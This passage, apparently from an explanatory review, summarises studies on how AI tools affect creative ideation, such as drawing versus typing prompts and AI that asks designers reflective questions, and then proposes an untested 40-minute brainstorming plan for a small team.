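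The students produced 68 mascots after drawing for the AI, compared with 55 after typing and 54 after drawing with labels. The researchers estimated a 74% probability that drawing increases the number, which is far from conclusive. They found no clear gain in variety or originality, and labels probably made the mascots slightly less original. Students clearly enjoyed drawing for the AI less than typing, and found it harder to convey what they wanted. No students drew for the AI and got polished pictures back, so the study can't separate the effect of rough pictures from the effect of drawing.

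Other work is mostly proposals. Koch, Liao and Casiez (2026), in *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation*, suggest that AI could ask designers why they are rejecting an idea, or give them fragments to combine. They argue that people who have worked out their reasons can defend an idea better in a group. In *Material for Thought* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026), writers set up characters for AI to play and then disrupt the story with events such as a power cut, but the paper includes no user study. Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffolding Flexible Ideation Workflows with AI in Creative Problem-Solving*, built a tool that explains an idea's risks on request. However, the tool starts with categories of AI ideas, so AI still comes first, and only three people had tried it.

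### A 40-minute session for five people

Suppose the organiser and four volunteers have 40 minutes to choose three ideas for the council. They could use the plan below, which combines these kinds of help. The plan is untested as a whole, like the phased session that Kamada and colleagues proposed, and the length of each step is a guess.

1. **Minutes 0–10.** Everyone writes down ideas alone, without AI. This step has good support from Girotra and colleagues' hybrid groups, whose members also spent the first ten minutes alone.

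2. **Minutes 10–13.** The team puts every idea on a shared board and saves a copy. The late-AI teams in *Too Late to Prune* give a clear reason to keep a record, but it's only a guess that having one will make people return to their early ideas.

3. **Minutes 13–19.** People read the board and add to it. Anyone who runs out of ideas can ask the AI which areas the team has neglected. Siangliulue and colleagues' experiment supports giving help at that point, and the impact-assessment teams tended to choose it themselves. Using a hint instead of an example is a reasonable guess.

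4. **Minutes 19–26.** Each person picks one idea and develops it on their own device while the AI asks questions. Maier and colleagues' experiments support this step directly. An ordinary chatbot will need instructions to ask one question at a time and not to offer ideas of its own.

5. **Minutes 26–31.** The team asks the AI for ten finished ideas and adds any that are new and worth considering. *Too Late to Prune* supports having a large pool of ideas before choosing. Its successful teams had AI from the start, however, so it's a guess that AI ideas will help as much when they arrive this late.

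6. **Minutes 31–34.** The AI groups the ideas and marks duplicates, and the team corrects its mistakes. The impact-assessment teams used this feature readily, but there is no evidence that it leads to better choices.

7. **Minutes 34–40.** The team closes the AI, so that nobody asks it for new ideas at this stage as many late-AI teams did. Each person privately picks three ideas, and then everyone compares their choices. Picking in private is a guess, meant to stop the first speaker from swaying the rest.
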